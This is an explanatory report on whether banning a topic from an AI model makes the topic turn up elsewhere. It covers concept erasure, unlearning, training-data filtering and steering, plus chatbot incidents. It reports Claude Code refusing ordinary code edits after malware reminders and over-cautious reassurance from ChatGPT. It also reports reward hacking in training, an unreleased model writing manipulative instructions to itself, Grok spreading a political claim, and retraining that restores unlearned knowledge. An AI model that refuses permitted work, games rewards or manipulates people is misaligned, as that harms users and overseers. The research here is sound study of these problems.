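Saha and colleagues report that leakage increased by 17.13% to 26.08%. These figures are percentage points. Leakage rose from 35% to between 52% and 61%, a relative increase of 49% to 74%. Three other recognition programs gave similar results. When the researchers repeated the test with four of the methods on two other versions of Stable Diffusion, the leakage rates were within half a percentage point of the original ones.

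Of the measurements covered so far, this is the best-controlled one of a ban moving content. The edited and unedited models used the same prompts and the same starting noise, so they differed only in the edit. Both models' prompts included the word "blue", so its presence can't explain the increase, whereas naming the forbidden topic could explain an increase when the ban was an instruction.

Comparison with the unedited model also suggests that colour leaks more than size. After erasure, the other object had the erased object's colour in 46% to 50% of pictures, depending on the method, up from 20% before. It had the erased object's size in 67% to 76%, up from 55%. The increase was larger for colour with all four methods in this comparison. Saha and colleagues conclude that size leaks most, based on the rates after erasure. Size is also harder to judge than colour, since a donut may look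 large just because there is no couch next to it.

### Why the attribute spreads

Saha and colleagues looked at attention maps, which show the regions of a picture that each word affects. Before erasure, when the prompt described a wooden bench and a bird, "wooden" mainly affected the bench. After they erased "bench" from the model, "wooden" affected the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird. On this account, erasing an object shifts its attributes to another object.

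That can't be the whole explanation, because the attribute also spread when the erased object still appeared. After the researchers erased "couch", a prompt for a large couch and a donut still produced a large couch in 58% to 66% of pictures. It produced a large donut in 74% to 83%, up from 32%. These rates add up to more than 100%, so both objects must have been large in at least 38% of the pictures from each method.

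Saha and colleagues' results don't show that methods which erase more effectively leak more, although the paper describes leakage as a trade-off for effective erasure. RECE removed the erased objects most thoroughly and had the second-lowest leakage, while SPM removed them least thoroughly and had the highest.

Leakage is much more closely related to damage to other objects. From UCE to SPM, leakage rises at every step as the share of objects kept falls. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just six methods and some are nearly tied. But it fits the idea that erasure generally weakens the model's ability to match words with objects, and that misplaced colours are one result.

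As a further control, researchers could erase something absent from the prompt, such as "zebra", and again ask for a blue couch and a potted plant. If the plant turned blue as often as it did after they erased "couch", the cause would be general damage. If it turned blue less often, losing the couch in particular would be part of the cause.

### A blue plant is not a relocated couch

Whatever its cause, this result doesn't show banned content moving into unrelated outputs. The prompt included the erased object, so it was on-topic. The colour was also in the prompt and had not been banned, and it only moved to another object in the same picture. A couch appearing in a picture of a beach would be closer to poison appearing in mortgage advice.

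Saha and colleagues did not find erased objects appearing in unrelated pictures, but their test wasn't designed to detect them. For prompts about other objects, they checked only whether the requested object was in the picture, so a giraffe beside an unrequested couch would have counted as a success. They could have searched the pictures they already had for unrequested couches before and after erasure.

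Erasing one object made the models worse at drawing others. After erasing "cup", the model drew a wine glass in 41% to 47% of the pictures that should have contained one, down from 91%. Erasing "blue couch" left the models unable to draw a blue chair.

Erased objects also persisted under other descriptions. When the researchers erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and other specific vehicles still produced a vehicle in 92% to 95% of pictures, compared with 96% before. Erasing "bird" stopped pictures of a bird but not of a red bird. Removing an object's variants one at a time worked better than removing them all at once.

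### Edits that leave other answers alone

Unlearning doesn't always noticeably damage other answers. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, RMU changed Zephyr-7B's score by less than one percentage point on each of eight ordinary tests in subjects such as science and common sense. Forgotten words were not deliberately inserted into these tests. Some other methods did more harm, and one of them cut the score on a common-sense test from 66.1% to 56.7%.

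Researchers can also switch off a topic while the model runs, without retraining it. They use a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks each hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active for a given text. They compare texts with and without the topic to find the features that respond to it, then set those features to zero.

In 2025, researchers used this method on Google's Gemma 2 9B to stop it from giving opinions on religion and politics. They reported no loss of quality in its answers to neutral prompts about subjects such as mathematics, science and history. This is good evidence against broad spillover, at least for one model and two topics. It is weaker evidence against relocation, because a history answer could contain an unnecessary remark about religion and still be accurate and well written.

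## Filtering a topic out of the training data

The bans discussed so far all apply to a model that has already learned the topic. A developer can instead remove the topic from the training text and train a model from scratch. If the filter works, the model has no knowledge of the topic to suppress or to let slip into an answer about mortgages. But a filter can miss documents, and a model can infer some of the missing content from the text that remains.

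### A word list and a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning the biology most useful for making weapons. They used WMDP, a multiple-choice test common in unlearning studies, to measure how much of this biology the models knew.

Their first filter is a word list. They had a language model pick technical terms out of about 15,000 papers on dangerous biology, then discarded terms that are also common in other biology papers, which left 6,178. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. About 92% of some 410 million web documents passed this way.

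The second filter, a classifier, checks the rest. It is a small language model that the researchers trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents. It scores how likely a document is to contain dangerous biology. The researchers set the threshold at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 because they would rather lose harmless documents than keep dangerous ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

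The word list caught 98% of the dangerous documents in a test, but it is crude because it includes ordinary medical terms such as "memory b cells" and "immunosuppressive therapies". Used alone, it removed 8.4% of the web documents. Adding the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 reduced this to 0.94%. If the classifier was right, roughly nine in ten of the documents that the word list removed were harmless.

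The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text and another on text without the documents the word list flagged. For a third, they also used the word list, but the classifier could restore flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens, which contain more scientific papers. The models had the same design and amount of training text, so comparing them isolates the filter's effect well.

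| Correct answers | Unfiltered | Word list only | Word list, then classifier at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, options shown | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| Dangerous biology, options hidden | 36% | 24% | 27% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 45% | 43% | 45% |
| Average of four general tests | 56% | 56% | 58% |

Guessing scores 25% on the first three rows. When the options were hidden, the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer and counted the most probable one as its choice. The filtered models scored about the same as guessing there, and they lost little or nothing on the general tests.

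The filtered models could have done badly on biology because the filter had removed exam-style questions, leaving them unfamiliar with the format. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on about 99,000 harmless multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points on dangerous biology, so the gap between them remained.

### Training the topic back in

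After unlearning, a small amount of further training often restored the content. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for much longer, and on the dangerous papers themselves. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, which the researchers put at more than ten times what existing safeguards for finished models had withstood. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles the hidden states for forbidden text, much as RMU does. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

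This is the strongest evidence for removal among the bans covered so far, but it has limits. The researchers say that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that someone who can run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect finding good training material to be harder. The models were also small, had not been trained as chatbots, and were evaluated on test questions rather than real tasks.

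A filtered model is also useful for studying unlearning because it shows how a model that never learned a real topic behaves. Many unlearning studies lack this comparison.

### Dangerous text in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using material in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of dangerous papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Models with circuit breaking often failed even when the prompt contained the answer, so the two methods complement each other. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

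Many chatbots search the web or read a user's files, so a filtered chatbot can still read a page about anthrax and could then leak that content into unrelated answers. A system prompt such as "do not discuss anthrax" also includes the word, and in the story experiments a word in the prompt was enough to cause a leak. A filtered model may leak less because it has fewer associations with the word, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test this.

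### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can also filter the data for later stages of training, as OpenAI did with words for creatures. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI filtered hacking out of its data for these stages before releasing the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the new model appears to share its base with the earlier Kimi K3. Moonshot found that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as its later training grew, although nobody had tried to teach it hacking. The company traced this to security material in the general training text and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and a program rewards success. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

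Moonshot then tested a version trained with the removed security data and the released model, which was trained without it, on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

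The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but about 48 points of the 57-point improvement over Kimi K3 remained without the security data. If that data had been the main source of the improvement, removing it should have raised the failure rate far more. Either the filter missed much of the security data, or a model can learn most of what hacking requires from ordinary coding practice.

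The result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because Moonshot did not train a new model from scratch. Hacking is also a different kind of target. A fact about a particular virus may appear in only a few thousand papers, and a model can't easily work it out from other text. Finding a flaw in a program, however, uses skills that the model also needs to fix one. Filtering should therefore work best on specific facts found in a small, recognisable set of documents.

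### Correct answers from models that never saw the facts

Even specific facts are sometimes easy to guess. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used TOFU, the test about invented authors, to compare several unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B with a version that had never trained on the facts in the forget set. They used a judge model to check whether each answer revealed the forgotten fact. The never-trained model revealed it on 23.75% of direct questions.

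One question asks what inspiration the author Elvin Mammadov took from his home city, Baku. The never-trained model's answer mentioned the city's rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere, and the answer in the forget set mentions its rich culture, history and bustling life. A model can produce such an answer from the question and the way TOFU describes other authors, so the match doesn't show that the model had learned anything about Mammadov.

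As in the test that asked the same question 128 times, the fair baseline is this model's score and not zero:

share left = (leakage after − never-trained leakage) ÷ (leakage before − never-trained leakage)

Kim and colleagues also asked indirect questions that leave out the author's name, such as what the father of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books does for a living. The last two columns below give the share left on these questions with each baseline.

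| Model | Direct leakage | Indirect leakage | Indirect share left, baseline of zero | Indirect share left, never-trained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.3% | 15.6% | 100% | 100% |
| RMU | 4.0% | 14.6% | 93% | 91% |
| ECO | 12.8% | 13.9% | 89% | 85% |
| CURE, their own method | 2.3% | 4.8% | 31% | 10% |
| NPO | 8.5% | 3.2% | 20% | None |
| Never trained on the facts | 23.8% | 3.6% | 23% | 0% |

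The choice of baseline has little effect on the results for RMU and ECO, which leak almost as much as the original model on indirect questions, but a large effect for methods that leak little. With a baseline of zero, CURE appears to leave 31% of the leakage, three times the figure with the proper baseline. A model that had never seen the facts would appear to have kept 23% of them.

On direct questions, all four methods leaked less than the never-trained model, so forgetting alone can't explain their scores. RMU's direct answers were often gibberish. CURE doesn't change the original model. It adds a step that checks each draft against a list of forbidden facts and rewrites it if necessary, so it also blocks lucky guesses.

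Kim and colleagues prefer this because they want to keep the facts out of answers, rather than imitate a model that was never trained on them. That is a reasonable aim for privacy.

Their results also include a rebound caused by an instruction. When they told the original model that it knew absolutely nothing about the forgotten material, direct leakage fell from 98.3% to 58.5%, but indirect leakage rose from 15.6% to 22.4%. If the instruction named the authors, it may have supplied the names that the indirect questions left out.

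The dangerous-biology test has the same problem with its baseline. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of questions. Three other models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answer options. In the earlier table, the results with the options shown exclude the 405 questions that all three models got right from the options alone.

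On the full set, the model whose training data was filtered with the word list alone scored 39.9%, ten points higher than the RMU model in the earlier retraining example. The two had different base models, but the gap fits the evidence from NPO that a model can score close to guessing because it is damaged.

### The argument for keeping some toxic text

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that filtering can make a later ban less effective, because a model needs a clear internal concept of something to avoid it and forms that concept from examples. The experiment in which a model had to avoid naming France supports the claim that a model needs a clear concept of what it is avoiding.

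They start from the fact that a model has more concepts to represent than it has numbers in a hidden state, so concepts have to share directions. They define

entanglement of a concept = largest value of |v · u| over all other concepts

where v is the direction of the concept in the hidden states, u is the direction of another concept, and both have length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction of its own, and 1 means that it lies on the same line as another. If toxicity shares a direction with informal speech, for instance, pushing the model away from toxicity also makes it worse at informal speech. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a rare type of sequence became less entangled when the researchers added more examples of it.

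They then trained versions of OLMo 1B, a small open model, on clean web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%, and they trained each version twice. Probes for toxicity were only about one percentage point more accurate on average with 25% 4chan text than with none. The researchers put more weight on the increase in the number of attention heads with very accurate probes, because their main method of control uses only the best 30 heads.

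That method, called steering, pushes the hidden states of those heads away from toxicity while the model writes. The researchers compared steering with an instruction to be respectful and with two kinds of further training. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' texts on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Later treatment | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
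| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. Steering helped most when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data, and helped less at higher percentages.

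Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the model gave the correct next token little more than half its former probability, on a geometric average. The weak steering results support Li and colleagues better. With weak steering, the 4chan model produced less toxic text than the clean model did with strong steering (16.3 against 19.8), and the steering did less damage (a loss of 2.65 against 2.88).

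However, the researchers kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models with 4chan text also trained on more text overall. Some of the benefit could come from the extra text or from seeing more informal writing. Training other models with the same amount of polite forum posts in place of the 4chan text would have tested this. The models were also very small, and the study covers only toxicity.

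The benefit also depends on the later treatment staying in place. Anyone who downloads the weights can switch off the steering, and the model trained on 4chan is then worse than the filtered one. Li and colleagues did find that strong steering protected the 4chan model slightly better against prompts designed to break its safeguards, which succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the filtered model. But that is a difference of only 15 prompts out of 200, which could be due to chance.

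O'Brien and colleagues suggest that both studies can be right because toxicity is a behavior, while dangerous biology is knowledge. A model can be rude without any specific knowledge, so removing rude text doesn't make rudeness impossible. But a model can't supply a precise fact about a virus if it has never encountered that fact and can't work it out.

They tested the first half of this on two small models from earlier work by Maini and colleagues, one of which had been trained on text without toxic and harmful material. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the other to retrain to answer harmful requests, and it was easier to get such answers from it with a prompt full of examples. Filtering a style or an attitude may therefore achieve much less than filtering a set of facts.

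### Testing a filtered model for relocation

None of these filtering experiments separately measured how often the banned content appears in off-topic answers. O'Brien and colleagues measured what their models knew about dangerous biology and how well they did on other subjects, but they didn't measure whether viruses came up in answers about those other subjects. Li and colleagues used some harmless prompts, but they reported a single average for harmless and toxic prompts.

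Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) provide a better template in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They continued training GPT-2 on non-toxic documents, generated 25 texts per prompt, and reported toxicity separately for toxic prompts, non-toxic prompts and no prompt. The last two conditions are close to an off-topic test. But GPT-2 had already learned from unfiltered text, so the study tested the effect of further training rather than of filtering the original training data.

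Researchers could run the missing test on the models from *Deep Ignorance*, which anyone can download. These models continue text instead of answering requests, so researchers would give the filtered and unfiltered models the same opening sentences on unrelated subjects, such as mortgages, recipes and the sea. A classifier for dangerous biology could then flag passages from both models for people to check.

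The test would need many texts, because the rates are probably tiny. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, researchers would need roughly 23,500 texts from each model, which is feasible with models of this size. Ruling out chance differences between training runs would be harder, because two runs can differ even on the same data and there is only one fully trained unfiltered model to compare with. A rise in all four of the main filter combinations in *Deep Ignorance* would be more convincing than a rise in one, but a second unfiltered model would help more.

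The researchers would also have to account for the text that replaced the filtered documents. In the version that used the classifier near the end of training, O'Brien and colleagues substituted documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of science about the same. That model was therefore trained on more harmless biology that shares vocabulary with the banned material. If ordinary talk of viruses became more common in its texts about mortgages, the replacements could be the cause. To check, the researchers could train a control model with the same replacements, but leave the dangerous documents in and remove some unrelated text instead.

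## Incidents in which chatbots raised a topic nobody asked about

Outside experiments, users sometimes notice a chatbot returning to an irrelevant subject. Since 2024, popular chatbots have brought up goblins, a bridge and a supposed genocide in conversations about other things. A ban that moved content into unrelated answers would produce this behavior, but so would several other causes. To tell them apart, we need to know what the chatbot said, what the developer had done to the model beforehand, and whether any ban on the subject came before or after the incident.

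### How goblins got into ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company then checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors.

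A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate. If "goblin" had appeared in one answer in 100,000 before the rise, it would have appeared in fewer than three in 100,000 afterward. The company was not especially alarmed at the time.

Mentions rose much further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it:

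(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

A playful prompt could explain some of this, but not why goblins became more common from one model to the next. So OpenAI examined the reinforcement learning stage of training, comparing answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers containing either word. A reward unaffected by these words would do so in roughly half.

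OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as mentions increased under that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. This is compatible with the 78-fold gap, since mentions could rise fivefold in both cases, for example from 1% to 5% of answers with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.05% of answers without it.

The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model wrote more of them. OpenAI thinks the habit then spread and grew stronger because it used some of the model's answers as examples in later training. When it searched the training examples for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

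OpenAI retired the Nerdy option in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then used the words less. GPT-5.5 never had the option, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did even without Nerdy. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

This is a convincing explanation, but OpenAI did not report training a second model without the reward to confirm it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied a similar habit under controlled conditions. They trained small open models on answers that always included the word "goblin", using a different system prompt for each copy, and then tested each copy under other prompts. They calculated

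narrowness = goblin rate under the training prompt − average goblin rate under other prompts

A habit learned under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts. But after training under a playful prompt, goblins were 61.9 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others. The researchers also trained models on three other habits, including flattery, for a total of 120 models. Habits generally stayed more confined to the training prompt when that prompt moved the model's hidden states further from those it had with no system prompt (correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B).

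To test whether closeness causes the spread, researchers first trained a model to answer under the playful prompt as it would with no system prompt. When the model then learned to mention goblins under the playful prompt, the habit spread a little more, and narrowness fell from 61.9 to 51.3. Training the playful answers to resemble those of other characters also lowered narrowness, to between 55.0 and 60.4, so the evidence that closeness causes the spread is modest for goblins. The evidence was stronger for flattery, where narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6, compared with a fall to between 11.3 and 14.0 for the other characters.

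These results fit OpenAI's explanation, which doesn't require a topic ban. A reward tied to an unusual personality might have had a limited effect on ordinary answers, but reusing the answers that mentioned goblins in general training could have made the habit part of the model's default style.

### The ban that followed the goblins

When OpenAI employees tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding agent, they immediately noticed its references to goblins. OpenAI responded by adding a line to Codex's instructions forbidding talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Simon Willison, who blogs about AI software, quoted the line on April 28, 2026. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* points out that the line appears twice in the prompt.

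OpenAI added the ban because its chatbot was already mentioning goblins, about five months after it first measured the increase. Someone who saw this prompt and a goblin mention in the same week could easily mistake the ban for the cause.

The ban could still have made the problem better or worse afterwards. It puts the word "goblins" in the prompt of every coding session, and in the story experiments a word in the prompt was enough to influence unrelated text. But OpenAI has not published counts of goblin mentions with and without the instruction, and the other evidence is thin. Gizmodo reports that Barron Roth, a Google employee, searched the logs of his agents, which ran GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, a different program from Codex. One agent had used "goblin" several times in a day, apparently to mean "thingy". If OpenClaw did not include Codex's instruction, the ban can't have caused those mentions.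 Other users complained about goblins in Codex itself. If they already had the instruction, it had not fully worked.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested an instruction that conflicted with a trained habit. They trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it accepted all of them when it had no system prompt. A system prompt telling it to refuse reduced this to 26.2%, while the original model accepted none. The instruction suppressed most of the habit, with no sign of a rebound. A ban on goblins may work similarly, although accepting a request is a very different habit from using a favourite word.

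Anyone with Codex can test whether banning goblins puts them into unrelated answers, because OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins in its prompt. A tester could run the same coding tasks with and without those lines and count the mentions of creatures in the answers. The test should also include a third version of the prompt that names goblins without forbidding them.

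It's also unclear whether other words took the place of the banned ones. OpenAI found raccoons and pigeons by searching the training data, so their presence on the list of banned creatures doesn't show that they had replaced words banned earlier. A substitute could also go unnoticed, because nobody is likely to complain if Codex now writes "thingy" where it once wrote "goblin".

For later models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* reported that the company was cleaning up the data for GPT-6. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, but nobody seems to have published goblin counts for it. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed complaints about the newest models up to October 1. The complaints about Astra concern dense wording and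 repeated explanations, but according to the review, comparable measurements of new models are scarce.

Developers may be able to contain such a habit during training without a ban that names it. Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty that kept the model's usual way of answering close to the original. Some unlearning methods use a similar penalty to protect other knowledge. In a test of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, the penalty reduced cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried. The model kept the accuracy it had gained from training.

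### Grok and "white genocide"

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, spent several hours on the social network X bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about the player Gunnar Henderson's statistics. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Grok also kept mentioning a chant once used to protest apartheid.

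xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". So the instruction promoted the subject, and there is no sign that xAI had previously banned it. It was present even when the question was about baseball.

SpaceDaily reported that when a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the topic, the chatbot similarly replied that its creators had instructed it to address the subject. Chatbots can invent reasons for their behaviour, so this reply would be weak evidence without the company's statement. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the change had bypassed its usual review. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).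 xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

In July, Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR reports that xAI then removed a directive from the prompt. Willison first suspected lines telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI later blamed different lines, including one telling Grok it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. In either case, the instructions loosened a restriction rather than banning a topic.

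xAI also found that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. It added an instruction to distrust outside sources on questions about Grok's own identity. Unlike the ban in Codex, that instruction dealt with the cause and did not name the unwanted content.

### Golden Gate Claude

In 2024 Anthropic deliberately made a model that kept bringing up one subject. Its researchers had been breaking down the hidden states of Claude 3 Sonnet into features. One feature became active whenever the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. The researchers amplified this feature and let the public use the modified model for 24 hours.

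Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers to most questions. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In Willison's *Golden Gate Claude*, he asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

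Anthropic had not added an instruction or trained the model further, so we know the amplified feature made the model keep raising the topic. This shows that a sufficiently active concept can appear in unrelated answers, which is one step a white bear effect would need. It doesn't show that a ban can make a concept that active, and Anthropic's later copying experiments gave little sign that it can.

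### Safety reminders in ordinary conversations

An incident would support the idea that bans move content only if unprompted mentions of a subject followed a restriction on it. There appears to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which banned content itself spread to unrelated answers after a ban. The closest reports concern safety reminders, and most come from users' complaints.

One such reminder, about malware, affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Rentier Digital, a personal blog, the software added the reminder each time the agent read a file. The reminder told the model to consider whether the file was malware and allowed it to analyse the file, but told it not to improve the code. The restriction was presumably meant only for malware, but the wording did not make this clear, and some users found that the model refused to edit ordinary code.

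One developer recorded 10,040 of these reminders in a single user's traffic over 32 days, and none of the files was malware. In *Regression*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, another user describes paying for sessions in which agents examined ordinary code, concluded that it was harmless, and still refused to change it.

The order of events fits relocation, because Anthropic's restriction came first and the model then considered malware during unrelated work. A remark such as "this file is not malware" could meet the definition if we count it as closely associated with the banned content. But the reminder explicitly instructed the model to check for malware, much as Grok's prompt called for a political response, and there are no reports of malicious code appearing in the results. The refusals are spillover, like DeepSeek-R1's refusals to write code for Falun Gong.

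ChatGPT had a different problem, which was giving emotional reassurance that users hadn't asked for. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI described its work on conversations involving psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms. Users of a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, complained that it treated them as if they were panicking when they only wanted information. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* quotes replies such as "First of all — you're not broken" and says some people cancelled their subscriptions.

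OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* acknowledges that the earlier model could seem "overly cautious or preachy", particularly on sensitive topics. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI also said the earlier model sometimes made unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. Samaa TV links the tone to safeguards that OpenAI introduced while facing lawsuits over users' mental health. This link is plausible, but it is a reporter's inference, and OpenAI made many other changes between models.

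Telling a distressed person to take a breath is the kind of response that safety training encourages. The mistake was giving it to people who were not distressed. So even if the safeguards were responsible, they didn't move forbidden material into other answers. In the goblin case, similarly, a habit rewarded in one setting spread to others.

Claude's unprompted advice to go to sleep may have a similar cause. The technology site Noqta reports that hundreds of users had described Claude telling them to rest or drink water, sometimes at 8:30 in the morning. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called this "a bit of a character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. Noqta attributes it to system prompt instructions about users' wellbeing and to a reminder that the software adds during long conversations.

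Anthropic confirms that Claude's system prompt contains guidance on handling sensitive conversations with care. An opinion piece in UX Magazine complains that the long-conversation reminder also told Claude to look for symptoms of mental illness, and that users could read this in the model's written reasoning. These instructions could make Claude mention sleep or health more often, but nobody has compared the same conversations with and without the instructions, and neither sleep nor drinking water was a forbidden topic.

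### Why incidents can't give a rate

Wu and colleagues propose measuring a verbal tic as

incidence = answers that contain the word or phrase ÷ all comparable answers

Screenshots record only some of the incidents and don't show how many conversations took place in total. Hundreds of complaints about bedtime advice could mean that the fault is common or that it affects a tiny share of a very large number of conversations. Forum posts also lead to more reports, because people who have read about a strange answer start looking for others.

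People don't report the times a chatbot keeps a sensitive topic out of an unrelated answer. In August 2026 Willison quoted a notice in the system prompt of Claude Opus 5 about US export controls that had led Anthropic to suspend two models in June. The notice, which includes instructions for how to respond if someone asks, is also present when a user asks for a pancake recipe. If Claude doesn't mention export controls, the user has no reason to post the answer. If Claude did mention them, even one such answer might be widely shared.

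Publicity can distort later counts too. After the Codex ban became public, people began joking about a "goblin mode" and trying to get the model to talk about goblins. A simple count after that date would include many answers to people who wanted to see goblins mentioned. For this kind of problem, Wu and colleagues suggest separately measuring the rate of uses that are unnecessary or inappropriate in context, which people have to judge by reading the answers.

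The order of events is often hard to establish because outsiders rarely know everything a company has put in the prompt. Willison found that the line xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in July did not appear in the prompts xAI had published. GPT-5 also seemed to receive a hidden system prompt from OpenAI even when programmers supplied their own. The malware reminders became known partly because a developer intercepted the traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic.

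A company may change a model without renaming it. Wu and colleagues report that on September 25, 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro with a version that repeated itself less, under the same name. A user comparing answers from before and after that date might think their own instructions had caused a difference that came from the new version.

Companies have better records, but they choose what to publish. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models misbehaved and said it would report more incidents quickly, even before it could fully explain them. *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* (Pearl, 2026) describes one in which an unreleased model wrote manipulative instructions to itself while summarising its own work. There were 27 such cases during training, but calculating a rate would also require the number of summaries without such instructions.

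Training is even harder for outsiders to examine than prompts. Only OpenAI had the scores and training answers that connected the goblins to the Nerdy reward. In late April 2026, users could see that the model talked about goblins and that a prompt told it not to, but they couldn't see the reward that preceded both.
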